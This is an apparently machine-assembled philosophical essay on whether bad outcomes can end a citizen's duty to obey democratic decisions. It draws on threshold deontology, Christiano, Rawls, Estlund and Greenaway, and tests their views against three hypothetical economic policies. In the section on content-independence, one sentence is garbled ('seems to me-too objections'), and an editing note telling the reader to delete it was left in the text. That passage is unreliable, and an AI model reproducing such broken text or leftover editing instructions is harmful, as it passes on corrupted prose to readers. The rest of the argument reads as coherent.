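# Threshold views of democratic authority: when do bad outcomes end the duty to obey?

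## What is democratic authority, and what would it mean for it to lapse?

Democratic authority is the power of a democratic decision to create a duty to comply, even for people who think the decision is mistaken. When a parliament raises income tax or a referendum settles a trade question, some people who voted the other way still believe the majority was wrong, and sometimes they are right. Defenders of democratic authority hold that these people should normally comply anyway.

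Hardly anyone thinks the duty to obey is unlimited. John Rawls, in the text reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, treated its limit as a conflict of duties. Citizens of a more or less just democracy have a duty to comply with the majority's laws, but they also have a right to defend their liberties and a duty to oppose injustice, and at some point the duty to comply stops binding. Rawls was thinking of unjust laws. A threshold view is more general. It holds that democratic decisions bind until the loss they cause passes a certain size, whether or not the loss is also an injustice. The idea comes from threshold deontology, the view in moral philosophy that duties hold despite bad consequences until the consequences become bad enough. A threshold view is hardest to apply when voters choose fairly, violate nobody's rights, and leave everyone much poorer than necessary.

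### Three meanings of legitimate authority

A government has de facto authority when it keeps order and most people do what it says, as a competent dictatorship can. Legitimate authority is a moral standing, and philosophers use the term for at least three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) lists as a liberty to rule, a power to impose duties and a right to rule.

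A state has the liberty to rule if it acts justifiably in giving orders and enforcing them by coercion. Nothing follows about what its subjects owe it: a city could be justified in towing a car whose owner did no wrong by parking there. The power to impose duties is another matter. Promising is the everyday model, since someone who promises to come to lunch creates a duty that did not exist a minute earlier. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour likewise gives drivers a duty to keep to it, together with a duty not to obstruct enforcement. (Some philosophers accept only the duty not to obstruct.)

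A right to rule adds that subjects owe their obedience to someone with standing to demand it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but the adviser lacks the standing to call the client to account for it.

Democratic authority is a power to impose duties. Many democratic theorists also believe in a right to rule, and hold that citizens owe obedience to the democratic assembly because they owe one another equal respect. A critic who says that a decision has "lost its authority" could mean that the power to impose duties, the right to rule, or the justification for enforcing the law has lapsed. The difference matters because a duty to obey might lapse while the state remains justified in enforcing the law.

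### Why a mistaken decision can bind

*The Content-independence of Political Obligation* (Valentini 2018) opens with a driver who is fined for going through a red light on an empty road and demands one good reason for having had to stop when nobody was in danger. The traffic warden answers that the law requires it. If that is a good answer, the duty to obey rests on the fact that the law requires the act, not on the act's merits. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent.

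Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence* (2017), explains content-independence with the example of a parent who sends a child to bed. The child would still have a duty to obey if the parent said "eat your peas" instead, but not if a stranger said "go to bed", because the duty depends on who gives the command rather than on what it says.

It follows that a decision can bind people who correctly believe it is wrong. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) uses the examples of a law against unlicensed gun ownership and a law setting the rate of income tax. If these laws have authority, citizens must get the licence and pay the tax even if there was no good reason to require a licence or to set the tax at that level. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Viehoff adds that authoritative directives are preemptive, meaning that citizens should set aside some of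 their other reasons rather than weigh the law alongside all of them. Valentini instead treats the law as one weighty reason among others. Adams argues that if mistaken commands never bound anyone, people would do whatever the balance of reasons supported anyway, and an authority could not settle disputes or coordinate anything.

Valentini calls the duty to obey *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can override it. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital still has a duty to stop at a red light, but may be right to run it.

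### What democracy is good for, and what it is good in itself

Democracy's instrumental value lies in its results. John Stuart Mill argued that spreading political power forces rulers to take account of more people's interests, and the economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Other arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* surveys, concern knowledge. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Real voters influence one another and share biases, so the theorem's assumptions rarely hold. Critics of democracy from Plato onwards have also appealed to results, arguing that people who know more should rule. Pure instrumentalists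 judge democracy by its results alone. Arneson, in *Debate: Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), holds that democratic government is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative.

The intrinsic value of democracy is the value it has apart from the quality of its results. Thomas Christiano's account, the best known, bases this value on public equality, the principle that people must be able to see that they are treated as equals. People disagree about justice, and their views of one another's interests are fallible and biased, so an equal say in making policy can show them that they are treated as equals, but no policy itself can. Viehoff's account depends instead on the absence of subjection, which means that in a relationship of equals, nobody decides common matters by having more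 power than the others. Viehoff accepts that flipping a coin could also meet this requirement, which shows how little the intrinsic value can depend on the quality of decisions, and gives other reasons to prefer voting.

A person can value democracy without thinking it has any special authority. Viehoff describes a "Hobbesian democrat" who thinks that only democracy treats citizens with equal respect, but also that people must obey any government able to keep order, elected or not. An account of democratic authority therefore has to explain why having an equal say gives the person who lost the vote a duty to obey.

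Christiano argues that people who disobey claim a greater right than others to determine how the shared world should go, and so treat their fellow citizens as inferiors. Viehoff doubts a simple version of this argument. People who disobey an unjust law need not think that their own judgment has special standing. They act because the law is unjust, and they would admit that they had no such reason if they turned out to be mistaken. Viehoff's own argument starts from a tax code. Suppose that one citizen, with some leniency from a tax inspector, could secure a private exemption, and that the code with the exemption would be slightly better overall. If only outcomes mattered, the citizen ought to take it. But taking it would be wrong, because the citizen would be using a power that others lack to settle a matter common to all. People who disagree, who need common rules, and who refuse to let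 unequal power choose those rules must therefore treat the result of an equal procedure as binding.

The argument seems persuasive when only small improvements to a tax code are at stake. It is less obvious that avoiding unequal power justifies accepting any outcome, and Viehoff does not say that it does. The good of relating as equals may not justify the expected harm to justice or the common good.

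### The threshold as a rule

Two quantities are enough to state the view. Take the outcome against which people measure a decision, for example the result of the best available policy, and call it the benchmark. The loss *L* is the amount by which the outcome of the decision falls short of the benchmark. The threshold *T* is the size of loss at which the duty ends. Then:

A democratic decision binds if and only if *L* < *T*.

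Raising *T* without limit gives pure proceduralism, the view that democratic decisions always bind. Few people hold it. In *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, Halstead (2016) calls it unpopular and names only Jeremy Waldron as arguably a defender, adding that Waldron seems to have moved away from it later. Lowering *T* towards zero gives something close to instrumentalism, the view that only results matter, since any avoidable loss is then enough to end the duty. The two are not identical, because disobedience can itself do harm, and an instrumentalist may think that people do better over the years by following a generally reliable government even when it makes occasional errors.

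Most theorists are somewhere in between, where Halstead distinguishes two positions. On the weaker one, society should use democratic procedures for their intrinsic value so long as they produce no substantive injustice, mild or severe. On the stronger one, democracy's intrinsic value justifies accepting mild injustice but not severe injustice. The stronger position is structured like a threshold view, and Halstead says many democratic theorists hold it, including Christiano. This is not a consensus in favour of *L* < *T*, for two reasons. Halstead asks which procedure a society should use, not whether a decision already made binds the people who opposed it. Also, the errors that matter here are severe injustices, defined by people's rights, so someone could accept everything Halstead says and still deny that a mere loss of prosperity ever ends a duty to obey.

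The threshold rule also differs from ordinary weighing, in which every loss counts against compliance, however small. Suppose the reasons for complying with a decision have a weight of 10, the loss it causes has a weight of 4, and a citizen has an unrelated reason against complying, such as a promise to a friend, with a weight of 7. Ordinary weighing puts 10 against 11, so the citizen should not comply. With a threshold of 10, the loss of 4 doesn't count, which leaves 10 against 7, so the citizen should comply. A loss below the threshold does not weaken the duty at all. If defenders of a threshold let smaller losses count too, their view is a form of ordinary weighing, and the threshold is only the point at which the reasons against complying outweigh the reasons for it.

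Any such rule may be incompatible with content-independence, because somebody has to look at what a decision does to know whether *L* is below *T*. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, quotes the legal philosopher Leslie Green as saying that a threshold condition of justice is "common ground" among theorists of the duty to obey, and then objects to the version in which the duty to obey each law depends on the justice of that law. On that version, people have to judge a law on its merits before obeying it, which content-independence was supposed to exclude. Walton prefers to say that the duty covers unjust laws too, and that the injustice sometimes defeats it.

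Valentini has a reply that seems to me-too objections of this kind largely sufficient: content-independent does not mean content-insensitive.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. Delete it, and this note; the text continues from here.]

One reply is that a duty can be content-independent and still be sensitive to content. In Valentini's comparison, a promise to meet for lunch binds because someone made it, whatever the merits of lunch, but a mafioso's promise to commit a horrible crime does not bind. The content of a promise can prevent a duty from arising even though it is not what grounds the duty. Valentini also proposes testing for content-independence by changing what the law requires, within the limits of the morally acceptable, and seeing whether the reason for obeying survives. A threshold view passes this test if those limits include every loss below *T*, because the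 duty is then the same for a good decision and a fairly bad one. Viehoff also offers some protection against constant appraisal. On this account, citizens should ask whether a general rule of disobeying in such circumstances would do enough good to make up for the threat to equality, rather than whether each decision is good enough to obey. Someone still has to apply the rule, so Walton's worry remains, but it is smaller if only large and obvious losses come near the threshold.

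### Three policies

A simple example makes the rule easier to examine. Average income in a country is 40,000 a year and would grow by 3% a year under the best available policy. That path is the benchmark. In a fair vote, the citizens reject the best policy and choose one of these instead:

- Policy (a) costs 20% of one starting year's income, or 8,000 a head, once. Income then returns to the benchmark. This is a one-time loss.
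- Policy (b) leaves income 1% below the benchmark every year. This is a level gap.
- Policy (c) gives growth of 2% a year instead of 3%. This is a compounding gap, a shortfall that grows each year because the rate of improvement is lower.

If the losses fall evenly, nobody drops into poverty, and everyone keeps the vote and the usual liberties, then the limits that Christiano and others place on democracy to protect basic rights and an economic minimum are not breached, and only the size of the loss could end the duty to comply. Even then, we can't apply *L* < *T* to any of the three policies until someone decides how many years of losses to count and whether to state *T* as a sum of money or as a share of the benchmark.

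## How does threshold deontology work, and does it carry over to the duty to obey?

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give the organs to five dying ones. But suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless somebody tortures one innocent person. Absolutists, most famously Kant, hold that the torture is still wrong. Many people cannot accept that, and threshold deontology lets them permit the torture without also permitting the surgeon to kill.

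Nozick left room for a threshold view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) but did not develop one. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations overall. In a footnote, he asked whether people may breach these constraints to avert "catastrophic moral horror", but he left the question unanswered. Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), complains that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely", whereas threshold deontologists stop at "to some extent".

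### What consequences count for below the threshold

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, worked out threshold deontology in response to the Landau Commission, an Israeli inquiry which had concluded that the General Security Service's past interrogation methods were largely defensible, both morally and legally. In *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), Moore argued that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible if it would save enough people. He set the threshold so high that perhaps no decision an interrogator really faces would reach it.

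Moore explains the structure with an analogy credited to Joseph Raz, in which water rises behind a dam but doesn't affect the valley until it spills over the top. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a defence of the view, adds that the water matters all along because every rise brings the overflow closer, even though it does no damage before then. If the threshold for torture is a thousand lives, for example, torturing someone is wrong whether it would save ten people or nine hundred.

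Consequences below the threshold still matter in choices that breach no duty. Someone who can save either ten people or nine hundred, without harming anybody, should presumably save the nine hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), which Moore wrote with Larry Alexander, a critic of threshold deontology, similarly describes a view on which consequences determine what to do wherever no special duty or permission applies. Voters who think a democratic decision harmful can likewise campaign, sue or stand for office long before the loss approaches *T*.

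Raz's idea of a protected reason could explain why nine hundred lives would have no effect on what the torturer ought to do. A protected reason is a reason for doing something that also strips some of the opposing reasons of their force. If the ban on torture works this way, the nine hundred lives are never weighed against it. But Moore also wrote that the consequentialist principle gains weight as the consequences get worse, until it outweighs the others, which seems to involve weighing from the start. In a later chapter, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore argued that the most stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold. This makes the change at the threshold less mysterious, since the same rule applies on both sides, but it is hard to tell apart from ordinary weighing unless stringency means something other than weight.

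Defenders of democratic authority have to make the same choice. Either a loss smaller than *T* doesn't count against the duty to obey, or it counts along with a citizen's other reasons against complying.

### At the threshold and beyond it

Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the threshold as the point where consequentialist principles override deontological ones, so that a forbidden act becomes permissible or even mandatory. Alexander objects that people who were not resources for others below the threshold suddenly become resources once it is reached. Cook replies that the overridden duty keeps some of its force. Punishing an innocent person to save a city remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall, and whoever does it may owe reparations.

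Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, denies that the act is wrong but agrees that something of the duty survives. Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander because a bomb's detonator is inside the bystander's body. Claudia can simply be proud, but we would think badly of Janik for feeling the same way. Johnson says the fitting response for Janik is "tragic-remorse", a mixture of guilt and anguish with an awareness that the act was necessary. The comparison shows that the two acts differ morally, but it is weaker evidence that only a deontologist can explain the difference, and Johnson concedes that consequentialists might explain it too.

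Alexander and Moore leave open how people should reason once they are past the threshold. They could maximise good results at the margin, as plain consequentialists do, or use a weighted sum in which harm they cause counts for more than other harm, or do something else. These approaches can give very different answers. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 1,500 people are in danger. Killing Ann would save 600 of them, killing Bob afterwards would save another 850, and killing Carl after that would save the last 50.

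- Someone who maximises at the margin kills all three, because even Carl's death saves 50 people.
- Someone who counts each killing as heavily as 100 deaths kills Ann and Bob but spares Carl.
- Someone who takes the dam literally does only what brings the danger back below the threshold. Killing Ann leaves 900 people in danger, so the prohibition then protects Bob and Carl.

Each of these has an unwelcome result. Maximising makes Carl the kind of resource Alexander complains about, and on the literal reading we let 900 people die right after a killing that saved 600. The corresponding question in politics is whether, once the loss passes *T*, people may disobey every law that lowers income or only enough of them to bring the loss back under *T*.

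### Fixed and sliding-scale thresholds

A fixed threshold stays the same whatever duty is at stake. If the threshold is a thousand lives, nobody may torture an innocent person or tell a lie to save nine hundred, though hardly anyone would accept that about lying. A sliding-scale threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that, in Alexander and Moore's example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Cook thinks that most threshold deontologists prefer the sliding scale and that it fits common sense better.

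A sliding scale also seems the better choice for democratic authority. A driver who ignores a parking rule and a president who stays in office after losing an election both disobey, but a harm large enough to excuse the driver for preventing it would be far too small to excuse the president. The scale must therefore rank breaches by how much they wrong other citizens, and the amount of money at stake cannot provide that ranking.

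Either kind of threshold has to be somewhere, and critics say that any particular place is arbitrary.

### Does the view collapse into consequentialism?

The sliding scale invites an objection that a little algebra makes clear. Let *B* be the harm that someone would avert by breaching a duty, let *w* be the wrongness of the breach, and let the threshold be *kw*, where *k* is a constant. The breach is permissible if and only if

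*B* > *kw*, or equivalently *B* − *kw* > 0.

A consequentialist who counts the breach itself as a bad result of size *kw* gets the same answer. Amartya Sen argued in 1982 that a threshold system must ultimately rest on comparing consequences, weighing how bad the results of keeping the constraint are against how bad it is to violate it. Alexander and Moore say that the sliding scale can perhaps be shown to give all the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts.

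Sen's equivalence depends on how people reason once the threshold has been passed. A consequentialist who counts each killing as equivalent to the loss of 1,000 lives would never kill Carl to save 50 people. A threshold deontologist who maximises at the margin would do so past the threshold, because killing then carries no extra weight. A threshold view can therefore avoid the equivalence by changing its rule at the threshold, but Alexander objects to that change.

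Moore replies differently, accepting that a threshold view is in some sense consequentialist but denying that the wrongness of an act is one more bad consequence. If it were, killing one person to prevent two other people from killing would be worth doing, since it would mean one fewer killing. The consequentialist can avoid that result only by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes, in which that person's own killings count for more. Most consequentialists hold that everyone has reason to promote the same outcomes, so they would have to give up a central part of their view to match Moore's verdicts.

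Saul Smilansky made the objection from the other side in a 2003 article, and much of Cook's thesis is a reply to it. If terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person, Smilansky argues, someone who chooses the punishment may be right but does not choose it as a deontologist. He considers threshold deontology a pluralism that mixes concern for duties with concern for consequences, and he argues that calling it deontology hides the mixture. Cook answers that the mixture is very uneven. Thomas Nagel once suggested that preventing fifty deaths would justify killing one innocent person, which Cook reads as a ratio of about fifty to one, far from the "half-and-half" position that Smilansky describes. Cook adds that duties come first in the reasoning, since theorists must decide how serious a duty is before they can ask how much harm would override it.

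For killing and torture, Cook's answer seems good enough. But Cook also holds that only someone who sets high thresholds counts as a deontologist, and the threshold in a view of democratic authority might be too low. If *T* were 2% of one year's income, fairly ordinary policy mistakes could end the duty to comply, and Smilansky's word, "pluralist", would fit better. This need not worry a democrat much, since a pluralist can still believe in a duty to obey. The more important question is whether losses below *T* count against that duty.

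Johnson derives both the constraint and its limit from respect for persons, rather than setting welfare against duty. The 10,001 people whom Janik could save have dignity too. To respect them, Janik must let them make a difference to the decision in at least some circumstances, which an absolutist never does. One could ask why respect permits harm to save 10,001 people but not to save five. Johnson answers that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a great deal must be at stake before anyone may do harm.

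### Greenaway's democratic version

Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, a master's thesis at McGill University, explicitly applies threshold deontology to democracy. The thesis concerns entrenched minorities, groups whose interests consistently conflict with the majority's and who cannot reasonably expect to change the result by political means. Greenaway asks why such a group should comply when, unlike people who lose an ordinary vote, it has no hope of winning the next one.

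Greenaway does not think consent can ground the duty to obey. Peter Singer had argued for something close to consent. He compared voters to friends who take turns buying rounds of drinks, where anyone who accepts the drinks leads the others to rely on a round in return. Greenaway, following Christiano, replies that friends at a table can see who is taking part, while most citizens don't know who else voted. Greenaway instead grounds the duty in the equal consideration of interests. A government must give equal weight to the interests of all its citizens, and one vote for each citizen is the minimum this requires. Greenaway rejects rule by wise guardians as an alternative to elections, partly because nobody is an expert in political morality in the way that some people are experts in mathematics.

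The threshold comes from the same principle. Citizens must comply only while the results of the procedure meet a minimum standard of equality, and those results fall below it when an entrenched minority's fundamental interests go unconsidered. Greenaway adds a threshold for the procedure itself, since equal votes can give equal weight to very unequal stakes. For example, if an office votes on whether to allow smoking at work, an employee with respiratory problems can lose to many colleagues who would mildly prefer not to go outside. Giving that employee extra votes would not solve the general problem, because there is no public measure of how strong anyone's interest is. Greenaway concludes that some mismatch between votes and interests is tolerable in any democracy, but that it becomes too great when a minority is entrenched. If the government acts to offset the entrenchment, the minority's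 duty to comply can return.

The thesis explicitly leaves several questions about threshold deontology largely unexamined: whether consequences can override all duties or only some, how to set the threshold, and what would show that the consequences have crossed it.

Greenaway's threshold also differs greatly from *L* < *T*, because it measures inequality rather than loss. If the cost of policy (a), (b) or (c) falls evenly on everyone, the whole country could become much poorer than necessary without coming near the threshold. A rich country that always ignored one group would cross it. Greenaway writes both that entrenchment overrides the duty to comply and that it undermines that duty. In Moore's account, the bad consequences outweigh a duty that has a separate source. In Greenaway's, the reason to comply is that the procedure considers everyone's interests equally, and entrenchment shows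 that it no longer does. The duty then has no basis, so there is nothing to outweigh. Philosophers call this undercutting. If that is the better reading, the thesis describes a conditional duty more than a duty that yields to consequences.

No later author seems to have applied the label to democratic authority. Moore and Jeremy Waldron held a *Threshold Deontology Debate* (2021) at Albright College, but the papers listed for it are about torture, moral absolutes and supreme emergencies in war.

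### From not harming to obeying

Killing the bystander compromises the dignity of a particular person, who has a complaint against Janik. The wrong in disobeying a democratic law is usually less severe. Christiano holds that people who disobey treat their fellow citizens as inferiors, and Viehoff holds that they use unequal power to settle a common matter. Disobedience is more like breaking a promise than like torture. Moore gives promises, vows and the requests of friends as sources of content-independent reasons, and people rightly break promises for reasons far weaker than saving a thousand lives. On a sliding scale, then, the threshold for an ordinary act of disobedience should be much lower than any threshold in Moore's discussion of torture.

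The difference between doing harm and allowing it supports the same conclusion. Johnson uses it to explain that Janik needs so much at stake because Janik would have to do harm in order to prevent it. But someone may do a good deal of harm by obeying a damaging law and none by disobeying it. An official who carries out a ruinous trade policy, for example, causes the loss rather than allowing it. So the usual argument for a very high threshold supports a high threshold for democratic authority only where disobedience itself would injure people. Any other support has to come from the value of equality between citizens.

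The number of people involved also matters. Janik can avert the whole disaster with one act, so the harm threatened and the harm averted are nearly the same. Citizens can rarely do that. In a country of ten million people, policy (a) costs 8,000 a head, or 80 billion altogether, and one person's refusal to pay a tax will hardly change that. Threshold deontologists compare a breach of duty with the bad consequences it would prevent. Applying this strictly means comparing *T* with only the part of *L* that a given act of disobedience would avert, which for most citizens is close to zero however large *L* becomes. Comparing *T* with the whole of *L* would instead permit people to disobey in ways that help nobody.

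A defender could apply the rule to groups and ask whether general disobedience would avert the loss. This is close to Viehoff's suggestion that citizens consider a general rule of disobeying in such circumstances, and it seems the more natural way to treat a decision that millions of people carry out together. But the group's members also have to agree that the loss has passed *T*, and if they don't, they face the same kind of disagreement that led them to vote.

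Some officials, such as a finance minister or the head of a central bank, are more like Janik because they might be able to prevent most of a loss alone. But Viehoff objected that the citizen with a private tax exemption used a power that others lacked, and a minister who blocks a democratic decision uses far more of that kind of power. On a sliding scale, the power that lets the minister avert a larger loss also raises the threshold the loss has to pass.

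Another risk arises when many officials could each act alone. Suppose a loss is below *T*, 300 officials each have a 1% chance of wrongly judging it to be above *T*, and any one of them could stop the policy. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real officials share information and biases, so this figure is only an illustration. But a rule that is safe for one careful person to apply can be unsafe when hundreds apply it separately.

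Crossing the threshold might also make disobedience permissible without making it a duty. Johnson stipulates that Janik must kill the bystander. Such a requirement is often plausible when bad consequences override a duty, because a reason strong enough to defeat the duty may be strong enough to require action. It is less plausible when the duty has merely lost its basis. Greenaway's entrenched minority no longer has a duty to comply, but it doesn't follow that it must resist. Similarly, a taxpayer doesn't acquire a duty to refuse to pay if refusing wouldn't prevent any bad outcome.

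What a person risks by disobeying also matters. People normally have some freedom to put their own projects and safety ahead of the general good. Alexander and Moore note that this freedom could have its own threshold, so that people lose it when the consequences of using it become bad enough. An official who defies a democratic decision may lose a job or go to prison. Suppose a loss of 100 billion would end the official's duty to obey, but only a loss of 500 billion would oblige the official to risk prison to prevent it. If the loss is 300 billion, the official may either obey or disobey.

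## Which theories of democracy already let bad outcomes end the duty to obey?

Several well-known accounts of democratic authority include a point where the duty to obey ends. They rarely use the word "threshold" for that point, and they disagree about what has to go wrong first. Some limits concern rights or injustice, others concern poverty, and others concern the reliability of the voting process as a whole. Policies (a), (b) and (c) are a useful test for all these limits because the citizens who choose those policies lose only income.

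### Rights and public equality

Christiano derives both the authority of democracy and its limits from public equality. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) names three arrangements that can show people that society treats them as equals: an equal say in making the law, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources. Ordinary policies cannot show this, but people who disagree about nearly everything else can still see that these three arrangements treat them as equals. Christiano considers each arrangement necessary for public equality and the three together sufficient.

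An elected assembly has authority because it gives everyone an equal say. If it then knowingly takes the vote away from some citizens, or suspends their freedom of speech, it denies the equality on which its authority depends. Nobody has a duty to comply with that law. (This is undercutting rather than overriding.)

The violation must be publicly clear and affect the core of these rights, but it need not be large. For Christiano, a law that bars one innocent citizen from one or two elections has no authority. Even a major injustice leaves the duty to obey in place unless it is also a public denial of equality. A very unfair tax code, for example, may have full authority, since citizens can disagree in good faith about which taxes are fair.

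In *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, C. L. Ten (2011) notes that only the offending law loses its authority, and that people may still have practical reasons to obey it, such as not wanting to weaken the legal system. Christiano thinks democracy loses all its authority only in the most severe, widespread and unavoidable violations.

Ten also explains why Christiano gives liberal rights priority over other interests. Christiano compares the interests of two people at a time, so many small interests can never add up to outweigh one person's freedom of conscience. Christiano uses this method to defend rights, but extending it to economic losses would make policy (a) harder to object to. No single person loses more than 8,000, and a comparison between two people never includes the country's total loss of 80 billion.

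### The economic minimum and persistent minorities

Christiano's economic minimum looks more like a threshold on outcomes. People need some money to use their rights, so an assembly that leaves citizens without it deprives them of the means to act as equals. No particular statute is to blame, so the loss of authority isn't confined to one law. Christiano writes that the assembly's authority is "significantly weakened", and that people without the minimum need not accept as extensive a right to rule as others must. Ten replies that if the injustice is clear, it should affect every citizen's duty to obey, not only the victims'.

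The minimum still concerns only the level at which people end up, not how much they lose or fail to gain. Suppose it is 12,000 a year, and policy (a) takes 20% from everyone. A person who earns 14,000 falls to 11,200, below the minimum, while a person who earns 40,000 falls to 32,000, well above it. The policy reaches Christiano's limit if the government leaves the poorer person there. But if everyone earns 14,000 in a country where better policy would have given them 140,000, nobody is below the minimum, so the limit does not apply.

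Persistent minorities are a harder case. Like Greenaway's entrenched minorities, they almost never get their way in votes, usually because their society consists of blocs that share few preferences. In most democracies, people who lose on one issue find new allies on the next. A group with an even chance of winning each vote would lose twenty independent votes in a row only about one time in a million, so a record like that suggests the losses are not due to chance. The majority is sometimes tyrannical, but Christiano is more interested in the "pure" problem, in which the majority sincerely tries to be just yet judges everything from its own perspective. Indigenous peoples are his clearest example.

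Christiano concedes that giving a pure persistent minority the vote, liberal rights and enough money does not suffice to sustain democratic authority. He adds a minimum outcome standard, under which a group suffers injustice when its interests are not satisfied above some threshold. Meeting the standard would not by itself make a government legitimate, since a dictatorship could meet it. Christiano suggests partial self-government and strong rights of consultation as remedies, but it is not quite clear how much of the duty to obey survives until these are in place. According to the summary in *The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2008), persistent minorities weaken democratic authority, whereas according to the later reply they undercut it.

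Ten argues that the economic minimum and the outcome standard both bring substantive results back into Christiano's account, which aimed to keep them separate from the procedure. Christiano includes the minimum because people cannot exercise their rights without some money. They also cannot exercise them well without a reasonable education, yet he does not make democratic authority depend on it. If lacking one of these means weakens authority, lacking any other should weaken it too, and many more bad outcomes become relevant.

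The outcome standard is also hard to confine to persistent minorities. Ten mentions migrants desperate to enter or stay in a country, and criminals who serve excessive sentences because legislators believe popular myths about punishment. Either group may suffer more than a persistent minority does. Christiano could answer that only the persistent minority suffers a violation of public equality. But its members have the same votes and liberties as everyone else, and their difficulties may come from how interests happen to cluster in their society, without any policy of treating them as inferiors.

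In reply, Christiano emphasises a minority's influence rather than what it receives. A group that always loses has no effective way to shape the law, so its members suffer the same setbacks as people without a vote. They cannot correct the majority's biases, are not at home in their society, and are not recognised as equals. Every significant group therefore needs some minimum input.

This is a good answer about the criminals, at least where they keep the vote and can find allies on other issues. It is weaker for migrants, who often have no vote, and it does not address education. It also makes influence the standard, so a group's poor results are only evidence that it has too little influence, and democracy's authority no longer depends directly on outcomes.

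Neither version covers a population that makes itself poorer. The voters who choose policy (c) have plenty of influence and get what they voted for. People who support the best policy and lose every vote on growth would be a persistent minority only if they also lost on almost everything else. Even Ten's additional cases are injustices to particular groups.

### Injustice within limits

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that citizens of a nearly just society have a duty to comply with unjust laws that stay within certain limits. He imagines a constitutional convention whose members want just laws and must choose a procedure for making them. No feasible procedure guarantees just laws or always decides in any one person's favour. The members accept majority rule anyway, because it is better than having no agreement, and so they accept the risk of suffering from one another's limited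 knowledge and imperfect sense of justice.

Rawls describes the limits only roughly. In the long run, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups, and unjust policies should not cause too much hardship in any particular case. Nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties, whether their own or other people's. Rawls also calls the duty to comply "problematic" for permanent minorities that have suffered injustice for many years.

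Rawls's condition on hardship comes closest to *L* < *T*. Because it applies to particular cases, a severe enough loss might breach it even if everyone suffered equally. But Rawls is writing about the hardship of *unjust* policies, so extending the condition to policies that are merely foolish is a reconstruction of his view.

Some losses of prosperity are also injustices in Rawls's theory. The difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. An economic policy that leaves the poorest much worse off than a feasible alternative may therefore be unjust. But Rawls argues that people should not normally use civil disobedience to protest such policies, because the injustice is harder to establish than that of denying a minority the vote, which is usually obvious from a country's institutions. Judging whether a tax code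 benefits the poorest as much as possible takes economic theory, statistics and a good deal of guesswork, and people's own interests may bias their answer. Rawls would leave tax laws to the political process unless they infringe a basic liberty.

Rawls is discussing when to break the law in protest, which is a slightly different question from when the duty to obey ends. But the difficulty is at least as great for forgone prosperity. To show that policy (c) lowers growth by a percentage point a year, its critics must estimate how fast the economy would have grown under a policy the country did not adopt.

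Walton complains that theorists, including Rawls, hardly ever say how just institutions must be before people have a duty to obey them, or why. Walton proposes that the duty holds as long as keeping the current institutions is more likely to promote justice than replacing them with others or with none. The required level of justice therefore varies with the circumstances. People may have to obey quite unjust institutions if a revolution would probably make things worse, and the duty may lapse under better institutions if people could safely replace them with something better still. This test makes the duty depend on outcomes, but Walton measures outcomes by their justice and applies the test to whole institutions. So one ruinous budget would matter only as evidence of what the institutions were likely to do in future.

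### Doing better than chance

Choosing laws by coin toss would be fair, since no citizen would have any influence over the result, but almost nobody would accept it. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, infers that voting must also be better than random at reaching correct decisions. It must be the best, or close to the best, of the procedures that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. This rules out rule by experts, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A law made by such a process can bind even if it is mistaken, just as a jury's verdict binds the jailer even if the jury was wrong.

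Estlund defines a system as "better than random" if it beats chance on at least one of two comparisons and does no worse than chance on the other. The first is whether the system is more likely to pass a law that justice requires than to pass an arbitrary proposal. The second is whether a proposal that the system passes is more likely to be permitted by justice than an arbitrary proposal is.

For example, suppose a legislature considers 100 proposals and passes 30. Justice requires 20 of the 100, permits 40 without requiring them, and forbids 40. Choosing 30 at random would yield, on average, 6 required laws and 12 forbidden ones. A legislature that passes 9 required laws and 9 forbidden ones does better than chance on both counts, even though it fails to pass 11 laws that justice requires. Within limits, citizens must still comply with the 9 unjust laws.

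In the full version, important decisions count for more than trivial ones. Estlund thinks a complete weighting would be impossibly complicated, so he suggests focusing on six "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. (A justified war does not count, nor does the collapse of a system whose survival would be worse.) Any reasonable person would want to avoid these, and they are varied enough to serve as a sample. A democracy that does far better than chance at avoiding them probably does at least somewhat better than chance across all its decisions.

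Estlund uses the list to judge the procedure's general performance, so a single outcome on it does not by itself justify disobedience. One famine, or one law that causes a recession, does not show that democracy performs no better than chance. A democracy could also avoid all six outcomes while giving up an enormous amount of economic growth.

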